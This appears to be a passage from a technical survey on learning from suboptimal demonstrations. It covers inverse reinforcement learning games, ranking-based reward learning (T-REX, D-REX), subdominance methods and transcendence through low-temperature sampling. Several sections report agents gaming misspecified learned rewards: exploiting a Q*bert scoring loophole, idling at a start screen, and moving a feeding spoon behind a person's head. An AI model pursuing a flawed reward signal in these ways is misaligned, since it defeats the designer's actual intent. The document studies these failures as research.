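*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) lists three drawbacks of Syed and Schapire's approach: it needs hand-made features that combine linearly, it needs their correct signs, and it has to solve an MDP repeatedly. LPAL avoids the repeated solving when the transition probabilities are known, but it still needs such features and their signs.

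In the game, demonstrations cannot correct a wrong sign. Suppose the first feature in the example is actually bad, with a weight of −0.5, and the second has a weight of 0.5. The policy that was supposed to gain at least 0.5 now loses 0.25. The demonstrations only set the level that the learner has to beat, so more of them would give a more precise estimate of that level but would not fix the sign. With a value-based prior, enough demonstrations would outweigh the designer's mistake.

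Missing features can also weaken the guarantee. If the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to ε_R in any state, the guaranteed value falls by up to 2ε_R/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 per step can lower the guaranteed value by 1. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrator no longer holds when the true costs lie outside the assumed class.

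The learner's choice of policy can depend even on the units used to measure each feature. Suppose one policy gains 1 and 0.5 on two features, and another gains 0.6 and 0.8. The best mixture uses the first policy two-sevenths of the time and guarantees a gain of 0.71. If the designer measures the second feature in units half as large, the first policy gains 1 and 1 and the second gains 0.6 and 1.6, so the learner always uses the first. Syed proves that lexicographically optimal policies are less sensitive to some changes of this kind.

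The learner also needs a model of where its actions lead. When none is given, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating the transitions from the demonstrations and assuming that any action the demonstrator rarely took leads to a dead end. This pessimism is safer than the value-based prior's optimism when transitions are unknown, but it rules out improvements that depend on those rarely taken actions. The number of demonstrations needed grows roughly as S³A/ε³. With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, that is 4 million before constants and logarithms.

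Finally, planning for the worst weights can be too cautious. If the true weights in the example are 0.8 and 0.2, the second alternative would gain 2.2, but the learner chooses the first and gains 0.9. The learner also ignores any evidence about the weights in the demonstrator's choices, which a Bayesian learner would use. But because it doesn't rely on that evidence, its guarantee holds even if the demonstrator isn't trying to earn the reward.

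### Later uses of the game

Later researchers kept the game but often dropped the assumption that the learner knows the sign of each feature's weight. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) made the game practical for neural networks by improving the policy a little in each round instead of finding an optimal one. With non-negative weights, this method achieved at least 98% of LPAL's performance in grids of 4,096 cells, and in a grid of 65,536 cells it took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took 10. Unlike LPAL, which finds the global optimum, it can stop at a local one.

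In their larger tasks, including a driving simulation with 610 sensor readings, Ho and colleagues allowed weights of either sign. The learner then minimises the distance between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, so it gains nothing by doing better than the demonstrator. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) replaced linear costs with a more flexible class, because linear costs work only when they describe the demonstrator's behaviour well. This lets the learner imitate arbitrarily complex behaviour, but a class flexible enough to penalise any departure from the demonstrator also penalises improvements.

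Other work has relaxed the requirements for data and known transitions. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), the learner explores an unknown environment while it plays the game. The learner's total shortfall comes from imperfect policies, imperfect choices of costs, and the limited number of demonstrations. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) considers a learner that sees only the demonstrator's features, not its actions. Such a learner could, for example, learn from a video that shows how a car moves but not what the driver does.

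*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) points out that a system could learn the features from raw observations, so the designer would not have to make them by hand. But this would not reveal which features are good, so someone would still have to supply the signs to guarantee an improvement through the game. That may be difficult if the learned features do not correspond to anything a person recognises.

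## Surpassing the demonstrator by learning and optimising a reward

A learner can work out which features are desirable from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, because whatever increases along the ranking is probably good. Brown and colleagues used this idea in Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), an algorithm that learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations and then maximises it by reinforcement learning. The person who ranks the demonstrations need not be good at the task, and the learner sees only the states in each demonstration, not the actions.

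Suppose a simulated robot crawls 2, 3 and 4 metres in three demonstrations. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes all three look nearly optimal. T-REX looks for one that ranks 4 metres above 3 and 3 above 2. A reward for forward speed fits this ranking, and a robot trained to maximise it may crawl much further than 4 metres.

### Learning from a ranking

T-REX trains a neural network to predict the reward in each state. If R(i) is the sum of the predictions over run i, the model assumes that run j ranks above run i with probability

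P(j above i) = exp(R(j)) / [exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))].

This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to whole runs instead of single actions. Training minimises the ranking loss

L = −Σ log P(j above i), with the sum over all pairs in which j really ranks above i.

If the network gives the better run a total of 2 and the worse run a total of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the totals are swapped, the pair adds 1.31.

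Twelve demonstrations provide only 66 pairs, too few to train a network that takes a game's pixels as input. T-REX therefore cuts the runs into short pieces and labels a piece of a better run as better than a piece of a worse one. These labels can be wrong, but the method produces thousands of training examples. For most of the Atari games they tested, Brown and colleagues also required the piece from the better run to start no earlier in the game than the other piece. This favours reward functions that increase as the player makes progress.

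### Why rankings reduce ambiguity

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and rankings rule some of them out. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a demonstrator always chooses action a, the best of three. Of the other two, b is far worse than c. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for the others explains the demonstrations perfectly, but if a stops working, the learner has no reason to avoid b. Ranking c above b rules out this reward. Any strict ranking also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere.

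If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison requires that

Σ wᵢ · [μᵢ(better run) − μᵢ(worse run)] > 0,

where μᵢ is a run's total for feature i. This cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. Brown and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each random cut removes about half of the wrong weights that remain, so seven comparisons remove about 99%.

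Real comparisons do not narrow the set of possible rewards at random. If higher-ranked runs are always both faster and smoother, the ranking is consistent with a reward for speed, for smoothness or for both. Ranking more runs with the same pattern will not show which of these rewards is correct.

### Making a ranking out of noise

People may be unwilling to rank demonstrations, or may have only recordings of similar quality. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), a later algorithm by Brown and colleagues, creates its own ranking:

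1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Choose several noise levels, such as 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At each step, the noisy policy acts at random with this probability and otherwise follows the clone.
3. Record a number of runs at each level, for example 20.
4. Rank every run above all runs with more noise.
5. Learn a reward function from this ranking with T-REX's loss.
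6. Find a policy that maximises the learned reward.

D-REX needs no rankings or feature signs from people, but it relies on an implicit prior that more noise means worse behaviour. It gives positive weights to features that become rarer as noise increases and negative weights to those that become more common.

To justify this prior, Brown and colleagues count mistakes. They assume that each state has one best action out of A, and that the clone finds it with the same probability, β, everywhere. At noise level η, the probability of a mistake is then

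(1 − β)(1 − η) + η(A − 1)/A.

With four actions and β = 0.6, the mistake rate is 40% without noise, 57.5% when half the actions are random and 75% when all are. Its slope with respect to the noise level is β − 1/A, so noise adds mistakes only if the clone picks the best action more often than chance.

The biased demonstrator from the discussion of reward priors fails this test, because it chose the worse of two actions more often than random choice would. D-REX would rank the random runs lowest and learn to reward the worse action. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that demonstrations are better than random behaviour, but even a good demonstrator can have a consistent flaw. If a driver stops needlessly at every junction, noise makes these stops rarer, so the learned reward may favour them.

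In tests with two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased. But Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. For runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise, its loss is lowest when the middle run's reward is exactly halfway between the other two. The same is true for 0%, 1% and 100%, although a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none.

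Chen and colleagues found that performance usually falls along an S-shaped curve as more noise is added to a policy. Their method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward function and a policy from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It then scores noisy runs of the policy with the rough reward, fits an S-curve to the scores, and trains a new reward function to match the curve. On a simulated four-legged robot, the new reward had a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.62 for D-REX. The researchers also taught a real robot a table-tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster than the human demonstrations, with 40% more topspin.

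A better curve does not help with behaviour that noise never produces. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that a robot that walks backward can earn even less reward than one that moves at random.

### When improvement is guaranteed

Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for surpassing the demonstrator. Let the learned reward be a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. The true reward in state s is the learned reward plus an error, ε(s), and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute error in any state. If π* is the truly optimal policy and V(D) is the average value of the demonstrations, the learner is sure to beat that average when

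V(π*) − V(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal. The policy error, ε_Φ, is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the learner's policy π̂ and those of π*.

The proof bounds the learner's own shortfall, which is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = Σ wᵢ · [μᵢ(π*) − μᵢ(π̂)] + E(π*) − E(π̂),

where E is the expected discounted total of the reward errors under each policy. The sum over features is at most ε_Φ, because no feature differs by more than that and the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Each E is at most ‖ε‖∞ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) in size. In the worst case, the learned reward undervalues every state that π* visits and overvalues every state that the learner visits, so the two errors add up. The learner's shortfall is therefore no larger than the right side of the condition. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than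 that, the learner is closer to optimal.

With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.02 and a policy error of 0.1, the demonstrator must fall short by more than

0.1 + 2 × 0.02/0.1 = 0.5.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 10. When the optimum is 10, the learner is guaranteed to beat a demonstrator that achieves 9.4. The guarantee doesn't cover a demonstrator that achieves 9.7, because its shortfall is too small, though the learner might still do better. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and with the same errors the guarantee holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than 4.1.

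The condition is stricter than necessary. If the learner's policy is optimal for the learned reward, π* cannot earn a higher return than it under that reward, so the sum over features cannot be positive. The ε_Φ term then drops out, and the example requires a shortfall of only 0.4.

In practice, a designer can't check whether a learned reward meets the condition without knowing the true reward, because the shortfall and both errors depend on it. The reward error is the largest error across all states, including those far from any demonstration. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 in a single state raises the required shortfall to at least 10, the entire range of possible values.

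### Results in games and with robots

Brown and colleagues tested both algorithms on demonstrations from partly trained reinforcement learners. T-REX received 12 demonstrations per game, ranked by true score. D-REX received 10 unranked demonstrations from different and often better players, so the two algorithms' results in the table are not directly comparable.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
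|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

Each algorithm beat the best demonstration in all but one of its games. However, these scores come from the best of three training runs, and a user without access to the true score could not tell which run was best.

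Some of the improvement had little to do with the demonstrator's intentions. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Brown and colleagues also trained a player without demonstrations, giving it a reward of 1 for every moment it stayed alive. It beat the best demonstration in three games, scoring 17,074 in Q*bert, 5,584 in Beam Rider and 69 in Breakout. But it scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing, so D-REX must have learned more than a preference for survival. Brown and colleagues gave D-REX some help here by adding four runs of doing nothing to the bottom of each game's ranking. Without these runs, the learned reward sometimes led the player to wait at the start screen forever.

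T-REX had both its clearest success and a clear failure on simulated robots. A one-legged robot travelled 15.1 units after learning from demonstrations that reached at most 3.7, compared with 15.9 after training on the true reward. A four-legged robot travelled only 7.3 units, although the best demonstration reached 54.6. D-REX improved the one-legged robot's score from 1,168 to 2,072, but GAIL, which is designed only to imitate, reached 2,700 from the same demonstrations.

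T-REX can also learn from human demonstrations or rankings. With demonstrations by novice players, it beat the best novice's score in three of five games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 compared with 4,210. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing objectives. When paid online workers ranked computer-generated demonstrations, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, although many of the workers' comparisons were wrong. In Beam Rider, it scored 3,457 even though only 63% of the comparisons were correct.

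The order of a demonstrator's attempts can also serve as a ranking, assuming that practice improves performance. With this ranking, a two-legged robot travelled 51.4 units, compared with 46.9 for a ranking by true score. The best demonstration covered 12.5 units.

### Accurate rankings, wrong rewards

A network can rank runs almost perfectly and still learn the wrong reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons for each of three robot-arm tasks. They created runs of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX adds noise to a clone, but used the true reward to label the comparisons.

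| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from the front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and the reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

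In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, a robot that folded its arm and spun scored 45.0, while one that usually reached the target scored 3.4. Reinforcement learning searches for states with high predicted reward, including states where the prediction is too high. New comparisons from the same source rarely contain such states, so high accuracy on these comparisons does not imply a small ‖ε‖∞.

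Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. Removing joint angles and speeds from the inputs in the reaching task greatly improved performance, but a designer must know that they are irrelevant. Another remedy is to ask people to compare examples of the new behaviour that the learned reward produces, which could reveal that putting a spoon behind the head is bad. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

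### Beating each demonstration on every feature

A learner can also surpass mixed-quality demonstrations without relying on a single learned reward. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, assume that the designer can list features for which less is always better, such as time taken or sudden movement. As in Syed and Schapire's game, a learner that does better on every feature is better whatever the weights are. But this learner compares itself with each demonstration separately rather than with their average, so the demonstrators may all have different priorities.

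No single policy may beat every demonstration on every feature, so Ziebart and colleagues minimise a measure of how far the learner falls short of doing so. For feature k, the subdominance is

max(0, αₖ · [fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration)] + 1),

where fₖ is the total cost. It reaches zero only when the learner's cost is lower by a margin of at least 1/αₖ. The learner can add up the subdominances over features or use the largest.

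Suppose the learner takes 4 seconds with a jerkiness of 2, and both values of α are 1.

| Demonstration | Time | Jerkiness | Subdominance for time | Subdominance for jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clumsy | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the smooth demonstration affects how the learner behaves. If the clumsy demonstration had taken 40 seconds with a jerkiness of 30, this learner would behave the same way, but one that matched average features would become slower and jerkier.

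Training alternates between finding the best behaviour for the current cost weights and raising the weights of features on which that behaviour does not win by the margin. It also adjusts the margins. The demonstrations on or inside the margin are called support vectors, and their number gives a guarantee about new demonstrations from the same source. If the learner uses the largest subdominance and has K support vectors among N demonstrations, it will on average match or beat at least a fraction

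1 − K/N

of new demonstrations on every feature. With 40 support vectors among 200 demonstrations, that is 80%. If the learner adds up the subdominances instead, the guarantee applies only to each feature separately.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the summed version on recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target. The learner did at least as well on every feature as 78% of new demonstrations. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches average features, did so for 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data. The researchers call their learner's behaviour "superhuman", but the term here refers only to six measures of the cursor's position, speed and acceleration. Their method needs a model or simulator of the task. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) extends the method to classifiers, with measures of accuracy and fairness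 as the features.

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) drop the cost weights and train a neural network policy to reduce subdominance directly. They start from the idea that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough, by standards that may change with skill or fatigue. If the features capture what the demonstrator cares about, beating a demonstration on every cost guarantees that its demonstrator would find the result acceptable. Some versions of the method compare parts of runs, so the policy can learn from a good landing at the end of a bad flight.

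The table shows average true scores. The middle columns are for T-REX with its usual inputs and with the new method's cost features.

| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | T-REX with cost features | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 199 | 199 | 198 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 113 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| One-legged robot | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah robot | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
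| Walking robot | 891 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Landing, human demonstrations | 173 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

The subdominance column is for a version that trains in the simulator and compares whole runs. It beat the average demonstration in every task, including the one where human pilots gave the demonstrations. But Shah and colleagues tried five versions on the human data, and the other four scored between −487 and 6.

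A learner can beat demonstrations on the listed features without earning more reward. On the one-legged robot, GAIL beat demonstrations on every feature 6.4 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, but its true score was 601, below the demonstrators' 858. In the landing task with computer-generated demonstrations, a version of the new method that learned its own features from comparisons beat demonstrations on the original features more often than any other version, but scored −269.

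### Improving on mixed-quality data without rewards

Rankings and cost features both require someone to judge what is good. A few expert examples can replace them if the aim is to improve on a larger collection of mediocre behaviour. *Value from Observations* (Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combines expert demonstrations that show only states, as a video might, with background data that includes actions but may be of poor quality.

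In the simplest version of their method, VfO, every expert transition earns a reward of 1 and every background transition earns 0. The learner estimates the value of each state from both sets of data. States from which the combined data tend to lead to expert behaviour get high values, even if they appear only in the background data. The learner then clones the background actions, but gives each one a weight of

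exp([r + γv(s′) − v(s)]/λ),

where r is the reward, v is the estimated value, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and λ controls how selective the learner is. Suppose γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and the current state has a value of 2. A background action that leads to a state worth 3 gets a weight of 4.1, while one that leads to another state worth 2 gets 0.67. The learner therefore copies the better action about six times as strongly, although nobody has ranked the two.

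On three of four simulated robots, at least one version of VfO performed nearly as well as a comparison method that knew the true rewards. All the methods did poorly on the fourth, the one-legged robot. VfO did worse than ordinary behaviour cloning when the background data mixed expert runs with completely random ones. The main task there is to separate good runs from bad, and Bloesch and colleagues suspect that VfO's values do not differ enough between the two.

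VfO can also generate its own background data. Bloesch and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of a poor policy, trained a new policy on them and repeated the process 20 times. Three of the robots were still improving at the end, while the one-legged robot levelled off early. The learner surpassed the policies that produced its background data, but Bloesch and colleagues do not expect it to surpass the expert, because the reward it maximises measures how closely it follows expert states.

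## Surpassing demonstrators by averaging out their errors

A learner can also surpass its demonstrators without estimating rewards if the demonstrators make different mistakes. When their errors are scattered, the most common choice is often right even if many demonstrators are wrong. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a learner earns a higher average reward than the best individual demonstrator in its data. They worked out when a model trained only to predict its demonstrators' choices can achieve this.

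### Why copying the average is not enough

Suppose k demonstrators respond to the same inputs, and each is equally likely to have produced any given example. Let fᵢ(a | x) be the probability that demonstrator i takes action a on input x. With unlimited data, a learner that fits the record perfectly ends up with the average of these probabilities, f̄ = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ. The average reward, R, is linear in the action probabilities, so

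R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

A learner that samples its actions from f̄ therefore cannot beat the best demonstrator, and it matches the best one only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

This proof treats each response as a single decision. In a task with several steps, averaging the demonstrators' choices at each step can help or hurt. The earlier task gives a reward of 1 for two correct choices in a row. If one demonstrator gets only the first choice right and another only the second, both earn 0, while a learner that averages them at each step earns 0.25 in expectation. If the reward instead requires two matching choices, and one demonstrator always plays AA while the other always plays BB, both earn 1 and the learner earns 0.5 in expectation. A learner that remembers its first choice can tell which demonstrator it is following, and its value is again the average of theirs.

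### Taking the most probable action

The learner can do better by using the same probabilities differently. The usual method is to sample at a lower temperature, τ, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1. The paper's formula instead applies the exponential function to the probabilities, which gives different results at intermediate temperatures but has the same limit as τ approaches 0.

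Zhang and colleagues prove that always taking the most probable action beats the best demonstrator if and only if sampling actions also does at every sufficiently low temperature. The proof is short because the expected reward changes continuously as the temperature falls to zero.

In the simplest case, one demonstrator knows the best action but sometimes acts at random. If there are four actions and the demonstrator acts at random 40% of the time, it takes the best action with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The demonstrator scores 0.7, while a learner that always takes the most probable action scores 1. In theory, the learner still scores 1 when the demonstrator acts at random 99% of the time, because the best action has a probability of 0.2575 and each of the others has 0.2475. But the learner has to detect that difference from the demonstrator's responses.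 To make the expected gap twice its standard deviation, it needs about five responses to the same input when 40% are random, and about 20,000 when 99% are.

The result also holds for specialists who know different things. Suppose there are three specialists and four actions, only one of which is correct on any input. Each specialist is perfect on a different third of the inputs and picks at random on the rest, so each scores 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.5.

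On any input, one specialist gives the correct action a probability of 1 and the other two give it 1/4. The correct action's average probability is 0.5, and each wrong action's is 1/6. A learner that samples from the averaged distribution scores 0.5, the same as each specialist, but one that takes the most probable action scores 1. It does not need to identify which specialist is reliable on that input, because the other two guess evenly across all actions, which raises every action's average by the same amount.

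### Mistakes that demonstrators share

Now suppose that on some inputs all three demonstrators take the same wrong action 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time. The average is also 60% to 40%, so lowering the temperature makes the learner take the wrong action more often.

| Temperature | Correct with separate specialists | Correct with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
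| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is the same failure as with a single biased demonstrator, and adding demonstrators with the same bias does not help.

The demonstrators' most probable action can be wrong even if one of them knows the right one. In the example with three specialists, suppose the two who don't know the answer share a misconception, so that each takes the same wrong action with probability m and otherwise picks at random. The learner still chooses correctly as long as m is below one half. Above that, the wrong action is the most probable one on every input, and the learner's score drops from 1 to 0. At m = 0.6, each specialist scores 0.4, so the learner does worse than all of them.

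The theory therefore depends on the demonstrators' errors not coinciding. It also assumes that data is unlimited, that all demonstrators respond to the same inputs, that the learner can represent any set of probabilities, and that every input it may later face can occur in training.

### A prior that common actions are better

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes temperature sampling as the solution to an optimisation problem. If π(a) is the learned probability of action a, sampling at temperature τ is the policy q that maximises

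Σ q(a) · log π(a) + τ · H(q),

where H(q) = −Σ q(a) · log q(a) is the entropy, which measures how evenly q spreads its probability. This is what a learner would do if each action earned a reward equal to the logarithm of its frequency and the learner also valued some randomness. In that sense, lowering the temperature acts as a prior belief that common actions are better.

Unlike the rewards in a value-based prior, these rewards come from the demonstrations. More demonstrations therefore give a more precise estimate of which action is common, but they cannot disprove the assumption that frequency indicates quality. D-REX, which ranks behaviour by how much noise it contains, relies on a similar assumption.

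Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give a condition for when the assumption helps. If α = 1/τ, then the rate at which the true reward changes as α rises is

Cov(true reward, log π),

where the covariance is over actions sampled at the current temperature. It is positive when better actions tend to be more common. At τ = 1, it is 0.27 for the separate specialists and −0.10 for the shared mistake. A designer can't calculate it without knowing the true reward, but a small set of examples with known answers would give an estimate.

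### Chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing the board or being told the rules. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

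At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after moves by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. The estimate rose a lot in a few positions and changed little in most. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

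The researchers suspected that the model capped at 1500 failed because its data were less diverse. They sampled a million games from each dataset and measured the entropy of players' moves in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Entropy fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players may share more of their remaining errors.

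This explanation is plausible, but three datasets cannot establish it, because raising the cap changes the players' skill as well as their diversity. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 also reached similar ratings, which could mean that a network of this size cannot play much better without seeing the board. The entropy comparison leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

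That gap also affects the theory, because after about move 15 a position is unlikely to have appeared in the data, so there are no recorded votes to count. The network has to treat similar positions as if they were the same. Zhang and colleagues found that its internal representations group positions partly by who is winning, which suggests it can do this to some extent.

### Choosing characters instead of moves

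The chess models apply temperature to each character rather than to each move, so lowering it does not always favor the most probable move. Suppose a model gives the pawn move e4 a probability of 0.4 and three knight moves 0.2 each. The most probable move is e4, but all knight moves begin with N in chess notation, so the most probable first character is N, with a probability of 0.6. At a temperature near zero, the model therefore plays a knight move.

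At τ = 0.25, applying the temperature to whole moves raises the probability of e4 to 0.84, while applying it to each character lowers it to 0.16. Tomihari and Sato prove a general version of this result for language models, which write text in small units called tokens. Applying a temperature below 1 to each token, rather than to the whole answer, gives too much weight to beginnings that could continue in many different ways.

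*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a model gives the wrong label when it always picks the most probable next token, even though the correct label is the most common among many sampled answers. Choosing the most common answer avoids this problem, but sampling many complete answers requires more computation.

Tomihari and Sato compared the methods on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary sampling solved 50.8%, token-level sampling at τ = 0.25 solved 68.3%, and an approximation to sharpening whole answers solved 71.4%. Token-level sampling therefore achieved most of the gain with less compute. Training the model on its own sharpened answers and then using token-level sampling at low temperature raised the result to 72.2%. A network with random weights solved no problems with or without sharpening, although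 sharpening made its answers more probable under its own predictions.

Researchers now use the same idea to explain how language models improve without outside feedback. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proposes that a model may give its best answers a high probability but have difficulty finding them by ordinary sampling. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that sharpening during sampling could compete with reinforcement learning on a true task reward. However, it also found that reinforcement learning was highly unstable when the reward was the model's own log-probability, so that the model was trained to seek answers it already gave a high probability.

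### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way for a learner to surpass a group. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

- In skill denoising, demonstrators make independent errors and the learner takes the most common answer.
- In skill selection, demonstrators know different subjects and write more about what they know.
- In skill generalisation, the learner combines facts from different demonstrators to answer questions that none of them could answer.

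They tested each one with a network of about 54,500 invented facts, such as where a fictional person died. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs based on their own partly false beliefs, and a language model learned from the paragraphs.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had independently chosen false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones, so the right answer had the most votes even without a majority. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of an individual expert, as expected from the two-line proof.

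That proof does not apply under selection, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and right 20% of the time in the other's. If questions are split evenly between the two fields, each expert is right 60% of the time. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a learner that copies the text at a temperature of 1 surpasses both experts without any voting, because it is right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92% of the time.

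Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts, a and b, a learner that samples from the mixture can surpass both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b) · (gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on an input and g is the share of the examples for that input that the expert wrote. In other words, the better expert on a subject must tend to write more about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is always right, the other is always wrong and the first writes 90% of the text, the condition holds, but the learner scores 0.9 and the first expert scores 1.

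In the experiment, the model achieved nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even if each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own subjects. However, the experiment seems to have drawn each expert's false beliefs at random, as in the denoising test, so it is not a strong test of whether selection can overcome misconceptions that many non-experts share.

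Generalisation was harder. The test questions required two connected facts from different experts, such as who governs the place where a certain person died. A model with a billion parameters trained on the individual facts and on 80,000 examples of connected pairs in which one expert knew both facts. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple method that guessed from the type of question. More varied wording of the individual facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate fact first raised it to more than 60%, but this turns the task into selection, because some expert knows each fact.

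Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner biased towards simple solutions should generalise by combining facts when that takes less storage than memorising every connected pair. In a simplified model, this happens once the number of training pairs exceeds the number of facts plus a constant for the storage needed to combine them. The experiment, with 80,000 pairs and 54,500 facts, probably met this condition, but the model got most questions wrong. Real networks are apparently less biased towards simple solutions than the argument requires.

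The taxonomy also does not cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Strong students of weak teachers

A student can surpass even a single teacher whose errors are not random, if the student can't easily reproduce them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out to explain why GPT-4, trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, gave better answers than GPT-2 did. They prove that, for predictions of a number,

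student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them,

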